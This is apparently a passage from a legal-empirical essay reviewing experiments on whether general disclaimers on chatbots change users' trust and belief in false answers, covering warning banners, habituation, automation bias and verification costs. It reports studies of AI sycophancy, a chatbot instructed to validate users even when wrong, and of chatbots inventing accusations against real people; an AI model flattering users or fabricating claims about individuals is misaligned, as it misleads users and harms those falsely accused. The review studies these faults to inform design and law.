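| Trickle-down economics | ChatGPT | A passage praising AI, before the article |

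After a one-minute word puzzle, participants rated how much they agreed with seven statements about trickle-down economics, and then rated how much they trusted AI-generated information.

People who read the article with no message about AI agreed with its claims more than people who read about the radio host. Adding ChatGPT's notice had no significant effect on readers' agreement or their trust in AI. The long explanation lowered their trust in AI-generated information but did not significantly reduce the article's influence. In a second experiment, the researchers again found lower trust but no significant reduction in influence, whereas correcting the misinformation afterwards did reduce its influence.

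In both experiments, people who had just read why AI is unreliable trusted it less in general, but a particular AI-written text still affected their views. This is a problem for Judge Cason's prediction that readers who knew ChatGPT was unreliable would disbelieve what it wrote until they had checked it.

The evidence about the short notice is weaker. With about 100 people per group, the first experiment could reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 standard deviations or more. Spearing and colleagues also calculated that the trust ratings were only 1.57 times as likely under the hypothesis that the notice did nothing as under the alternative, which is almost no evidence either way. The article's subject also matters, because it argued for an economic theory. Readers can be persuaded by an argument without trusting its author, but they can't work out by reasoning alone whether a stranger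 has embezzled money.

An average can also hide opposite reactions in different groups. Spearing and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Kreps and colleagues that tested a disclaimer that an article might contain misleading information and AI-generated content. Among Democrats, the disclaimer made a story that suited their politics less credible but had no effect on a story that didn't. Among Republicans, the pattern was reversed.

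The results may differ partly because the researchers asked different questions. Nahar and colleagues asked whether each answer was accurate, which is closer to what a court asks about the meaning of a statement. Spearing's team asked what people thought about the subject afterwards. That is closer to how an accusation does harm, since an employer who reads one about an applicant is forming an opinion of the applicant rather than judging the chatbot's accuracy.

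### Reminders at the end of each answer

A general warning can also be part of the answer. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested one that began "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem". It went on to explain that the chatbot might not know the user's full context. They added it to every piece of advice that one group received, and compared that group with people who received the same advice without it. (Other groups in the experiment, which had 400 participants in total, saw different interventions.)

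Each participant answered two difficult logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two photographed jars. They answered alone first, then read advice from GPT-4o and answered again. For the logic questions, the advice was right half the time. For the jars, the researchers counted advice as good if it was closer to the truth than the participant's own estimate.

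The table leaves out cases where the advice agreed with the participant's first answer. For the jars, following the advice means moving more than halfway towards it. The last column applies the d′ formula from the previous section to these percentages.

| | Followed good advice | Followed bad advice | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic questions, no disclaimer | 66% | 56% | 0.26 |
| Logic questions, disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 0.70 |
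| Jars, no disclaimer | 80% | 61% | 0.56 |
| Jars, disclaimer | 74% | 53% | 0.57 |

On the logic questions, people who saw the disclaimer followed bad advice less and, if anything, followed good advice more. Bo and colleagues found that the ratio of the rate of following good advice to the rate of following bad advice rose from 1.17 to 1.62 (p = 0.04). The disclaimer group was also the only one that gained less confidence from following bad advice than from following good advice. On the jars, people who saw the disclaimer followed good and bad advice less by similar amounts, so their ability to tell the two apart hardly changed. Neither drop was significant at this threshold for counting advice as followed. When only complete adoption counted, the disclaimer significantly reduced reliance on bad advice, from 32% to 21%.

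I consider the logic result promising but unconfirmed, because it comes from only two questions and about 100 people per group. It is also one of 36 comparisons between an intervention and the control group, and with that many, one or two would probably reach p < 0.05 even if no intervention had any effect. Overall, the warned group's final answers were not significantly more accurate.

The tasks also differed from looking up a fact. Bo's team avoided factual questions so that participants could judge the advice by thinking about it, and asked them not to use outside sources. Participants told to "remember to verify" could therefore only think again, which can expose a bad argument about logic but can't establish whether a plausible court case exists.

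Bo, Kumar and colleagues had already tested a similar disclaimer in a real course, as they report in *Disclosures & Disclaimers*. They gave students in a Canadian university's database course a tutor built on GPT-4, which the students could use for an assignment worth bonus marks. Of the 219 students enrolled, 199 completed the assignment. For one group, the researchers instructed the tutor to end each reply with a warning about its limitations. Students answered the first question alone and could then revise their answer with the tutor's help.

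The tutor handled that question badly. After using it, students lost an average of 0.10 marks out of 1.0, while their confidence in their answers rose by almost one point on a seven-point scale. Students who saw the disclaimers lost 0.05 marks, compared with 0.14 for those who didn't (p = 0.06). The warned students changed slightly fewer of their selections, an average of 1.04 compared with 1.26 (p = 0.19). They also wrote longer messages to the tutor, perhaps because they explained their questions more carefully.

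The researchers write in their discussion that the disclaimers improved students' performance, and the later LSAT paper cites the course as a case where a disclaimer reduced overreliance. The p-values don't justify that much confidence. Counting the study as a failure of disclaimers would be equally wrong, because the difference in marks is about 0.27 standard deviations, larger than many effects that researchers consider worthwhile. A larger trial could settle the matter, but it would need to use fixed answers, because an instruction to add disclaimers may also change other parts of what the model writes.

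Both trials used reminders that appeared within the reply and were worded as if they came from the chatbot. A reader has to pass such a reminder to finish the answer, but not ChatGPT's standing notice at the bottom of the screen. The results are therefore better evidence about caveats in answers than about that notice.

### A disclaimer on true information

A general warning can also do harm if it makes people doubt true answers. Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues, in *AI talking science*, tested this in Germany in October 2023. They asked 508 people to imagine that a friend wanted advice about sunscreen containing nanoparticles. Everyone read the same accurate conversation with a fictional chatbot. One group first saw a disclaimer saying that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and that the quality of its answers might suffer.

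The disclaimer had no significant effect on how trustworthy people found the chatbot or how credible they found the information. It significantly lowered ratings of the chatbot's objectivity, but the researchers had decided beforehand to disregard effects this small. Their threshold was equivalent to about 0.30 standard deviations, twice the 0.15 used in the previous section. The estimated reductions were about 0.14 standard deviations for trustworthiness, 0.12 for credibility and 0.20 for objectivity. All three effects are small, but they are in the same direction, and the study was not designed to detect effects of 0.15.

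People's existing attitude to chatbots was a far stronger predictor of their trust than whether they had seen the disclaimer.

At the end, 55% of participants answered incorrectly when asked whether they had received information about ChatAI's data sources. That figure seems to cover the whole sample, including people in the group without a disclaimer who wrongly remembered one, so it isn't the share of readers who missed the disclaimer. Excluding the participants who answered incorrectly did not substantially change the results, which suggests that inattention wasn't the only reason for the weak effect.

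Greussing and colleagues cite an older experiment in which a warning had more effect. Spence and colleagues (2019) made people suspicious of the accuracy of news delivered by a robot, and those people found the news less credible and were less willing to act on it. Greussing and colleagues also mention a more recent study of AI-written texts in which disclaimers had no consistent effect.

### Flattering advice and the 0.15 threshold

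The largest experiment concerned a different fault in chatbots, sycophancy, which is the tendency to agree with users even when the users are wrong. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) analysed data from 2,610 people who discussed a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot that had been instructed to treat their actions as reasonable and justified.

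Three of the four groups had a banner above the conversation throughout. The basic banner read "This chatbot is AI, not human." The sycophancy banner warned that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The impact banner added that this had been shown to harm people's relationships and well-being.

The sycophancy and impact banners significantly lowered people's trust in the chatbot, their ratings of its objectivity and their willingness to use it again, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. The basic banner had no detectable effect. No banner significantly changed the chatbot's influence on how far participants thought they had been in the right, or on how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising.

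The researchers had specified in advance how they would decide that a banner didn't help. The 95% confidence interval had to exclude any benefit of 0.15 standard deviations or more. In the following table, a positive number means that the banner helped, by making people less sure that they were in the right or more willing to repair the relationship:

| Banner and outcome | Estimated benefit | 95% confidence interval | Excludes a benefit of 0.15? |
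|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, being in the right | 0.05 | −0.06 to 0.15 | Borderline |
| Sycophancy, being in the right | 0.08 | −0.03 to 0.19 | No |
| Impact, being in the right | 0.09 | −0.02 to 0.20 | No |
| Basic, repair | 0.03 | −0.08 to 0.14 | Yes |
| Sycophancy, repair | 0.06 | −0.05 to 0.17 | No |
| Impact, repair | −0.01 | −0.12 to 0.09 | Yes |

Only two of the six results clearly meet the researchers' standard for "no meaningful benefit", and neither of the two results for the sycophancy banner does. The banners may do nothing, or they may have an effect too small to establish with 2,610 people.

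The difference between shifting perceptions and leaving influence unchanged is also less sharp than the title makes it sound. The impact banner lowered some ratings of the chatbot by 0.11 standard deviations, which was statistically significant, and lowered people's belief that they were in the right by a similar 0.09, which was not. There is stronger evidence of a difference for repairing the relationship, where the banner's estimated effect was almost exactly zero.

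Everyone in this experiment talked to the flattering chatbot, so the results can't show how much the flattery changed people's views. Ibrahim and colleagues rely on earlier studies for that. If flattery shifts people's views only slightly, even a banner that removed half of its influence would have a small effect.

It is also unclear how far the results apply to false facts. The participants judged their own conduct in a dispute they knew first-hand, and most people like to hear that they were right. Someone who reads that a stranger was convicted of fraud has less at stake, which might make a warning easier to heed, but also knows less about the case. The researchers ask whether a label such as "This chatbot is AI, and may make mistakes" would have a similarly limited effect against hallucinations, but they leave the question open.

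### A university chatbot with its warning at login

All of these experiments compared a warning with no warning. There is much less evidence about where to put the warning. For *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* (2025), Hannig, Trappen and colleagues surveyed students and staff at a German university that had its own chatbot. That chatbot showed a warning about false information only on the login page, while ChatGPT showed one below the text box throughout the conversation. Both used GPT-4o by default.

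Of the 526 participants, 116 regularly used both the university's chatbot and ChatGPT and answered the same questions about each. They reported noticing fewer hallucinations in the university's chatbot (3.23 against 3.85 on a five-point scale). But when the researchers put 50 questions to each system, the university's chatbot gave 25 false answers and ChatGPT gave 19. So users may have been missing errors in the university's chatbot, which had no warning on the chat screen.

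That explanation is plausible, but the survey can't establish it. The university's chatbot also had the university's name and colours. People used it mainly for work and study, whereas they also used ChatGPT privately, so they may have asked the two systems different kinds of questions. A difference of six answers out of 50 could also easily be chance.

Users reported being almost equally careful with the university's chatbot (4.18) and ChatGPT (4.13), for instance by checking important information elsewhere. There was no sign here that the line under ChatGPT's text box makes people check more. But the three questions about caution didn't form a very consistent scale, and people may overstate how often they check. Hannig and colleagues recommend adding a warning to the university's chat screen, partly because of Nahar's results.

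### Labels that identify the author as an AI

Readers might discount a text merely because it carries a label such as "AI-generated." In a second study, Greussing and colleagues gave 1,059 people equivalent information about sunscreen from either the chatbot or a named scientist. People rated the scientist more trustworthy than the chatbot (5.64 against 5.11 on a seven-point scale) and the scientist's information more credible (5.38 against 4.96). The researchers also cite a meta-analysis that found AI authorship slightly reduced credibility.

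Lower ratings don't necessarily make a text less persuasive. When Spearing and colleagues attributed their misleading article to either a human author or ChatGPT, its influence on readers did not differ significantly. The comparison had only about 100 people per group, so it could have missed a small difference. The researchers also describe studies in which an AI label on news headlines made people rate them as less accurate and want to share them less, whether the headlines were true or false.

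Chatbot users already know that they are talking to an AI, so telling them adds nothing. This is probably why Ibrahim's basic banner had no detectable effect. A label could matter more above a search summary, which readers might otherwise mistake for an extract from a website.

### Lessons about AI errors

A lesson might change how people use chatbots even if a one-sentence warning is too short to do so, but the results so far are mixed. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that an AI-literacy lesson improved how students regulated their use of a language model in a science task. Puppart and Aru (2025) report that a short AI-literacy intervention did not reduce overreliance on incorrect recommendations from ChatGPT. The two studies measured different outcomes, so both findings can be right. Students might learn to manage their use of a chatbot better and still accept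 mistakes they don't recognise.

Longer training doesn't fully protect people either. NEJM Clinician summarises a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI-literacy training worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. The researchers inserted serious errors into ChatGPT's suggestions for one group, which scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than the group given error-free suggestions. Everyone had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse. But the errors affected these physicians' work even though they knew far more about AI errors than a reader learns from "ChatGPT can make mistakes".

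### How much the review's verdict rests on

Blanchard and colleagues conclude that general warnings show "the weakest and most mixed effects" of the interventions in their review. The effects are certainly mixed, but it is less certain that they are the weakest, because only three of the 18 studies they reviewed tested a general warning: Kıyak's, Spearing's and the LSAT experiment. Those three don't include Nahar's experiment, which had the most favourable result, or the database course.

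The review also describes the LSAT experiment as the most direct evidence that warnings change awareness more readily than behaviour. That is hard to reconcile with the experiment, in which the main outcome was behaviour and the disclaimer did change it on the logic questions. The review's own table lists the study as examining reliance but not skepticism. Spearing's experiments support the claim better, since people's trust in AI fell while the article still influenced them, though even lowering their trust took a 174-word explanation.

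Judging from all the experiments, a general warning probably has a small effect on belief, perhaps 0.1 to 0.3 standard deviations, when people see it and have a reason to think about accuracy. Otherwise it may have no effect. The small studies that found no effect are mostly compatible with this estimate, as is Nahar's positive result. None of the experiments suggests that a one-line notice makes most readers treat false answers as false.

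### The evidence for each link

The broad reading of *Walters* requires a warning to succeed at five links, from noticing it to no longer taking the answer as fact. The experiments cover them very unevenly:

| Link | Closest evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Researchers usually put the warning in a banner, beside the answer or inside it. Hannig's survey compared two placements, but the chatbots differed in other ways. | Untested for a small, permanent line at the edge of the screen |
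| Understand | No experiment asked readers whether they thought that a whole story might be invented. Nahar's warning lowered ratings of conspicuous fabrications at least as much as subtle ones, which is mildly encouraging. | Untested directly |
| Apply | Nahar's readers seem to have applied the warning when asked about accuracy. Spearing's long explanation lowered trust in AI without significantly reducing the article's influence. | Works for some readers when something prompts them, doubtful otherwise |
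| Lower belief | Nahar found small reductions. Kıyak and Spearing found none, but could have missed a small one. | Probably a small effect |
| Lower it far enough | No experiment asked whether readers still took an answer as stating a fact about someone. Most of Nahar's warned readers did not mark subtly false answers as inaccurate. | Untested, and the closest evidence is unfavourable |

None of these experiments recorded whether a general warning made people look an answer up, as Cason expected a reasonable user to do. Bo's team did not let participants use outside sources in the LSAT experiment, Nahar's team recorded ratings and clicks on the answers, and Hannig's survey relied on users' own accounts of their habits. The only instruction in ChatGPT's notice is to "check important info." Researchers could easily test whether people follow it by giving participants a search page and counting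 how many open it.

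## Why warned readers still rely on wrong answers

A general warning can fail because readers stop noticing it, don't connect it with the answer, or find the answer convincing anyway. They may also decide that checking isn't worth the effort, or keep using a claim they have learned to doubt. Researchers have shown some of this with language models, particularly that longer explanations are more convincing and that trained doctors adopt wrong advice. The best evidence that people stop noticing repeated warnings comes from computer security, and most of the evidence on memory comes from news stories and videos, so applying either to chatbots takes some guesswork.

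### Seeing the same notice every day

People respond less and less to something they see repeatedly, which psychologists call habituation. In the first of two experiments in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues showed 15 people computer security warnings in a brain scanner on five consecutive days and tracked their eyes. On average, the participants' eyes rested on 9.1 points on the first day and 7.35 on the fifth. Their attention recovered only partly overnight.

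The second experiment measured behaviour. For three weeks, 102 students downloaded and ranked three apps each weekday from an app store that the researchers had secretly built. Before each download, the store showed a warning that listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers had told the students to refuse any app that requested one of four risky permissions, such as permission to delete their photos. Students who always saw the warning in the same design refused 87% of the risky apps at the start and 55% at the end. For students who saw a design that kept changing, the figure fell only to 76%.

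Some students may have read the warnings but stopped caring because they had already installed a risky app and nothing bad had happened. But this explanation applies to both groups, so the 21-point gap between them at the end is probably due to the design.

People can start paying less attention to a repeated warning almost at once. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, by Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, reports a large drop in activity in the brain's visual processing centres by the second time people saw a warning. In an experiment described in *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings*, the time people spent on a repeated message fell from about 15 seconds to 2 within three exposures.

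The notice under a chatbot's text box is probably even easier to stop noticing than the app warnings. Those warnings interrupted the students, varied in content and required a decision, whereas ChatGPT's notice is always the same and lets users keep typing. Someone who sends ten messages a day gets more than 3,600 answers a year, each displayed above that notice.

Researchers still need to test this on chatbot users. Todkar did not measure whether participants saw the disclaimers, and recommends eye tracking and tests of repeated exposure. Bo and colleagues had some promising results with a reminder to verify, but acknowledge that users may learn to ignore it. They expect such reminders to work best for new or occasional users.

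Asking users whether they saw a notice is much less reliable than tracking their eyes. In the experiment reported in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), one group saw a label before a conversation saying that they would be talking to an AI. Afterwards, 97.8% of them said they remembered it, but so did 29.5% of the control group, who had seen no label. A user's claim to have seen a disclaimer is therefore weak evidence that it was there, and a record of the screen would be better evidence for a company to provide.

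Designers could make sure people notice a warning by requiring them to click on it. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) tested this with 669 people who were using AI to write paragraphs about their views. A pop-up described ways AI can distort a text, such as by making political opinions seem more extreme. Writers had to acknowledge it before editing the AI's paragraph and again before choosing between that paragraph and their own. Without a pop-up, 23.1% of writers edited the AI's text. None of the pop-ups significantly changed that rate or how often writers preferred the AI's paragraph to their own.

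These writers knew their own opinions, so they could judge the AI's paragraph in a way that a reader can't judge a claim about a stranger. Many may have decided the distortion was acceptable. Even so, the result suggests that forcing users to notice a warning isn't enough to make it effective.

### Connecting the warning with this answer

Most people know that generative AI can make mistakes before a disclaimer tells them. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 US adults. Seventy percent thought generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, 18% thought it rarely does, and only 2% thought it never does. AI users and non-users were about equally aware of its mistakes.

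Respondents also highlighted phrases they liked or disliked in sample notices. "AI can make mistakes" got about 1.5 likes for every dislike, while "Verify the results" got 4. Kelley and colleagues, some of whom work for Google, recommend against repeating vague warnings to regular users. Popularity is a poor guide to whether a notice works, but the survey helps explain why general warnings might change so little, since they mostly repeat what readers already believe.

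Readers also need a reason to doubt the particular answer they are reading. A notice that is the same under every answer can't give them one, so they have to find another sign that the answer may be wrong. In the survey, 11% of those who described their checking habits said they check when an answer looks suspicious or absurd, or contradicts what they know. This can catch a claim that Paris is in Spain, but a false claim that a stranger once embezzled money contradicts nothing the reader knows. Kelley and colleagues make a similar point, that people who wait for a suspicious answer may miss errors that are hard to spot.

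People might also assume errors mostly happen to others, who ask harder questions or know less about the subject. Kelley and colleagues did not ask about this, but one respondent wrote that they might not check an answer if they knew the subject well enough to recognise a mistake.

*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) suggests that this confidence is often misplaced. In the experiment, 199 people answered six difficult factual questions, such as which non-primate animals first recognised themselves in a mirror. Each question came with a chatbot's answer, and three of the six answers were wrong. Participants could search the web or use any other source before choosing from four options.

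When the chatbot was wrong, people who felt more familiar with the topic were more likely to agree with it. Each increase of one standard deviation in familiarity was associated with about 1.5 times the odds of agreeing. Participants may have half-remembered the wrong answers, since the researchers chose ones that often turn up in search results.

Doubts about a particular question had a much stronger association with what people did. If participants thought that a question was too hard for the chatbot, they were far less likely to accept a wrong answer to it. They were also far less likely to accept a right one. So readers can apply what they know about AI errors to a specific answer, but these readers weren't good at choosing which answers to doubt. (They rated the difficulty after answering, so some may have called a question hard because they had found a source that disagreed with the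 chatbot.)

A general notice can work better if it gives readers a reason to be suspicious. Another group in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* learned before the conversation that the chatbot was there to persuade them, which made it less persuasive, according to the paper's subtitle. People know to be wary of a salesperson, but "ChatGPT can make mistakes" describes an honest source that is occasionally wrong, and most people generally believe such sources.

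### Why a false answer seems true

When a text is easy to read and understand, readers tend to take that as a sign that it is true. Repetition makes a statement easier to process and people more likely to believe it, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. In the first experiment on this, Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977) asked students to rate how likely plausible statements were to be true, in three sessions two weeks apart. The average rating of the repeated statements rose from 4.2 to 4.6 to 4.7 on a seven-point scale, and the increase was similar for true and false ones.

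The effect is small, and the statements were trivia, but a chatbot can easily repeat a false claim several times within an hour. ChatGPT gave Frederick Riehl the accusation against Mark Walters as a summary, then as a paragraph and finally as a complete legal complaint. A careful reader would count these as one piece of evidence because they all came from the same source, but they may feel like several.

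The conversational format may add to the effect. Yazan and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Anderl and others in which people found information more credible when it came in a conversation than in a static text like a Wikipedia article. They were also worse at spotting inaccuracies in the conversation.

There is more direct evidence that length makes answers convincing. UC Irvine (2025) describes experiments in which Mark Steyvers and colleagues showed 301 people a language model's answers to exam-style questions and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. People overestimated the model's accuracy in general. They were also more confident in answers with longer explanations, even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. (The team also varied how certain the model sounded, which is a kind of claim-level warning.)

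*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) found that explanations affect what people do as well as how confident they are. Its 308 participants answered difficult questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta, which sometimes gave only an answer and sometimes explained it with supporting details. The explanations made people rely more on Theta whether it was right or wrong.

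People relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself. Unlike a general warning, a contradiction gives readers a reason to doubt the specific answer they are reading. But only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions, so the result may depend on those three questions. Models that contradict themselves less often will also give readers fewer of these clues.

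Warned readers may still trust a detailed chatbot answer because detail is usually a good reason to believe a person. Someone who can quote a paragraph from a lawsuit and give its case number has probably seen the lawsuit, because inventing those details takes effort and can get a liar caught. A language model can write a case number for an imaginary lawsuit as easily as for a real one, and a one-line disclaimer doesn't tell readers that this makes detail a poor way to judge its answers.

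A friendly tone can also make an answer more persuasive. Yazan and colleagues randomly assigned participants to a neutral chatbot or a warm one, which gave the same answers but opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis. When the answer was wrong, the odds that a participant agreed with it were about twice as high with the warm chatbot (p = 0.03). Only seven of the 199 participants mentioned the chatbot's warmth when they explained how they decided whether to trust it.

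Warmth significantly increased agreement with wrong answers but not with right ones, a difference the researchers emphasise. However, the estimated effects were similar (0.72 for wrong answers and 0.66 for right ones, on the scale of their statistical model), and the effect on right answers just missed significance (p = 0.057). The simplest interpretation is that warmth makes people agree more with everything. The evidence isn't strong in either case, since the effect on all answers combined was not significant (p = 0.077), and when the chatbot was wrong, its warmth did not significantly reduce how often people found the correct answer.

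### Accepting the answer without checking

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice instead of checking for oneself. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review of studies from aviation, medicine and the military, in which Parasuraman and Manzey attributed the bias to limited attention. They found that people are especially likely to skip independent checks when they have a lot to think about.

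Some of the largest effects come from radiology. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they thought came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build up trust. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong:

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
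|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. They could check the suggestion against the mammogram, which they knew how to read, while a landlord reading a chatbot's accusation against a tenant has only the chatbot's answer to go on.

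*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) gives a much lower figure for experts in pathology, who abandoned a correct judgement for the AI's wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. The gap between the two results is smaller than it looks, because the 560 assessments include cases where the AI was right or the expert was wrong from the start, and the AI could not have misled the expert in those. Experts switched to the AI's judgement 67 times in all, and more than half of those switches were mistakes.

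These AI systems gave only a category or a number. A language model also gives an argument, which might make automation bias worse, though *Augmentation or erosion?* found no studies that had tested this directly.

Language models can mislead trained people. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the scores from the trial of AI-trained doctors mentioned earlier. Doctors who received error-free suggestions from ChatGPT scored 84.9%, while those whose suggestions contained errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. If the errors lowered scores only in those three cases, the second group scored more than 20 points below the first on them. Doctors in the trial were free to ignore ChatGPT and use ordinary medical references, but about 70% chose to consult it, according to NEJM Clinician.

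A link to a source can make people feel that they have checked an answer. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 46 doctors answered questions about skin conditions, read an AI's answer with its citations, and then decided whether to change their own. In 48 of these decisions, the doctor was right at first and the AI was wrong. Doctors kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the citations supported the AI's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did.

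The difference is large, but the citations may not have caused all of it. The researchers did not randomly assign which citations looked supportive, so a doctor who was already inclined to accept the AI's answer may have read its sources more generously. Kim and colleagues did vary whether sources were present, and in their experiment sources reduced reliance on wrong answers. Both results make sense if sources help when they expose an error and do harm when they seem to support the wrong answer.

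### Who checks, and when

The clearest evidence on whether people verify chatbot answers comes from Yazan and colleagues, because they recorded which pages participants opened. Each question had a web search button next to the chatbot. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened at least one non-AI website for every question, while 63 never opened one. Whether people checked depended mostly on the person. Those who trusted chatbots in general were much less likely to check, and whether the answer was wrong made no detectable difference.

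This evidence only partly supports Judge Cason's assumption that a reasonable user tries to verify a claim before believing it. Participants opened another source for more than 60% of the questions, but the conditions encouraged checking. Every page had a search button, participants received a small payment for each correct answer, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Many people dropped out when they learned they had to install the extension, so those who stayed may have been unusually diligent.

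Checking ordinary websites did not make participants significantly more accurate either, even when the chatbot was wrong. Yazan and colleagues chose questions on which online sources conflict, so a quick search could easily turn up the same mistake. Checking should work better when a single reliable source can answer the question, but accusations can be just as hard to check. Riehl, for example, couldn't prove through an online search that the lawsuit was imaginary, and only a phone call settled it.

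People check less when checking takes more work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggestions on a labelling task and were less likely to correct wrong ones if doing so took extra effort. A review of AI in medical education, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, similarly reports that people defer more to an AI when its output is harder to check.

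In the survey by Kelley and colleagues, 75% of those who answered a question about checking AI answers said they do so at least sometimes. That figure probably overstates how often people check, because someone who looks up one answer in 50 can truthfully say they sometimes check. The reasons people gave for not checking are more informative. Some used AI only for unimportant things, and some trusted it because it had been right before. Others said checking takes away the time they had hoped to save, including one who wrote, "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step."

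### When errors become rare

Checking answers feels more pointless as chatbots improve. According to OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5, which reports the model's safety tests, 4.8% of answers from the version that reasons before answering had at least one major factual error, compared with 22% for o3, an earlier reasoning model. The tests used questions typical of ChatGPT's users, with web search switched on.

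The following table shows what different error rates mean for a user who checks every answer, assuming that a check always finds the error and that errors are spread evenly:

| Answers with a serious error | Checks needed to find one error, on average | Chance that 20 answers in a row contain none |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | 1% |
| 5% | 20 | 36% |
| 1% | 100 | 82% |

If 20% of a chatbot's answers are wrong, almost everyone who checks 20 of them will find an error and see that the warning is true. If only 1% are wrong, most people who check 20 will find no errors and may conclude that checking was a waste of time. One respondent in the study by Kelley and colleagues described checking results at first and then becoming "more trusting" after using AI for an extended period.

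The law article *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023) argued that as AI systems improve, their mistakes will surprise people more, even though warnings will stay on the screen long after errors have become very rare. If so, a disclaimer could become less effective even if its wording stays the same.

Chatbots are especially prone to errors when they answer questions about obscure people. Users who mostly ask easier questions, such as ones about recipes and spreadsheets, may see hundreds of good answers and then trust the chatbot just as much when they ask about a neighbour. But a chatbot with an overall error rate of 5% or even 1% may be wrong much more often about private individuals.

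### Still using a claim after doubting it

A false claim can affect what readers think later even if they noticed the warning and doubted the answer. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect, and they usually study it by giving people a piece of information and then retracting it.

Ecker, Lewandowsky and Tang tested whether warnings stop people from relying on information after it has been corrected in *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation in memory* (2010). Participants read a fictional news story in which a later message corrected an earlier one, and then answered questions about the events. Those who had first read a detailed warning about this tendency relied on the corrected information less than participants without the warning, but still did so to some extent. A general warning that the media don't always check facts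 before publishing worked less well. Combining the detailed warning with an alternative explanation of the events worked best, though even that did not stop the reliance completely.

One explanation is that people remember events as a connected story. Removing a false detail leaves a gap, so the detail comes back to mind when a question touches on it, unless people have another account of what happened to put in its place. Someone who reads "ChatGPT can make mistakes" has less to go on than anyone in that experiment, because the notice doesn't identify the claim as false or explain what really happened.

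Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) tested warnings on deepfakes, which are realistic fake videos made with AI. In three experiments, people watched a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing. Most of those warned beforehand that the video was fake still relied on the confession when they judged the person. Even participants who believed the warning did so. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that their framing of the task might partly explain this, since people may have thought they were supposed to base their answers on the video.

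These warnings were much stronger than a chatbot's disclaimer because they identified a particular video as fake. But a video of a confession is also more vivid than a paragraph of text, so the size of the effect may be different for text. In the closest chatbot study, by Spearing and colleagues, a long explanation lowered trust in AI but did not significantly reduce a misleading article's influence.

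Readers may also forget the warning sooner than the claim. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, only 79.1% of the people who had read the disclosure about persuasion remembered it at the end of the same survey. An employer who asks a chatbot about a job applicant on Monday may remember an accusation of embezzlement on Friday but forget where it came from. Nobody seems to have tested this with false accusations from a chatbot, though researchers could easily do so by asking participants about the accused person again a week later.

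### When ignoring the warning makes sense

Much of this behaviour looks careless, but a reader who ignores a general warning is often making a good decision. Checking takes time, and most answers are right. It is worth checking an answer only if

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the answer is wrong, d is the chance that a check would reveal the error, L is what the reader would lose by acting on it, and c is the cost of checking. Suppose that 5% of answers are wrong, a check takes two minutes and it finds 80% of errors. It pays to check only if an error would cost the reader more than 50 minutes. If just 1% of answers are wrong, the threshold rises to more than four hours. Someone who wants to know when a film came out should ignore the disclaimer.

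Being too suspicious of an AI can also make people less accurate. In the experiment by Chanda and colleagues, the AI led doctors to correct 110 wrong answers and to change 23 right answers to wrong ones, raising their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. If a disclaimer had made the doctors ignore the AI, they would have avoided the 23 new mistakes but left the 110 old ones uncorrected.

Another possible reason the notice has so little effect in experiments is that readers already know how often chatbots are wrong and allow for it. The warned and unwarned groups would then give similar answers because both are suitably cautious. Kıyak and colleagues suggested something like this about their medical students. It can't be the whole explanation, because the people in Steyvers's experiments overestimated the model's accuracy.

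By this argument, it can be sensible not to check an answer. But skipping the check doesn't make an accusation any more likely to be true, so the reader should remember that they haven't checked it.

The bigger problem is that L includes only the reader's own losses. Suppose a landlord reads a false claim that an applicant was evicted from their last flat. Calling the previous landlord would take half an hour, and a landlord who turned away a good tenant would need perhaps an hour to find another. If 5% of the chatbot's claims are wrong and a call catches 80% of those errors, the call saves the landlord an average of 2.4 minutes, so it isn't worth making for the landlord's own sake. But if a wrongly rejected applicant has to spend 40 more hours looking for a flat, the same call saves the applicant an average of 96 minutes.

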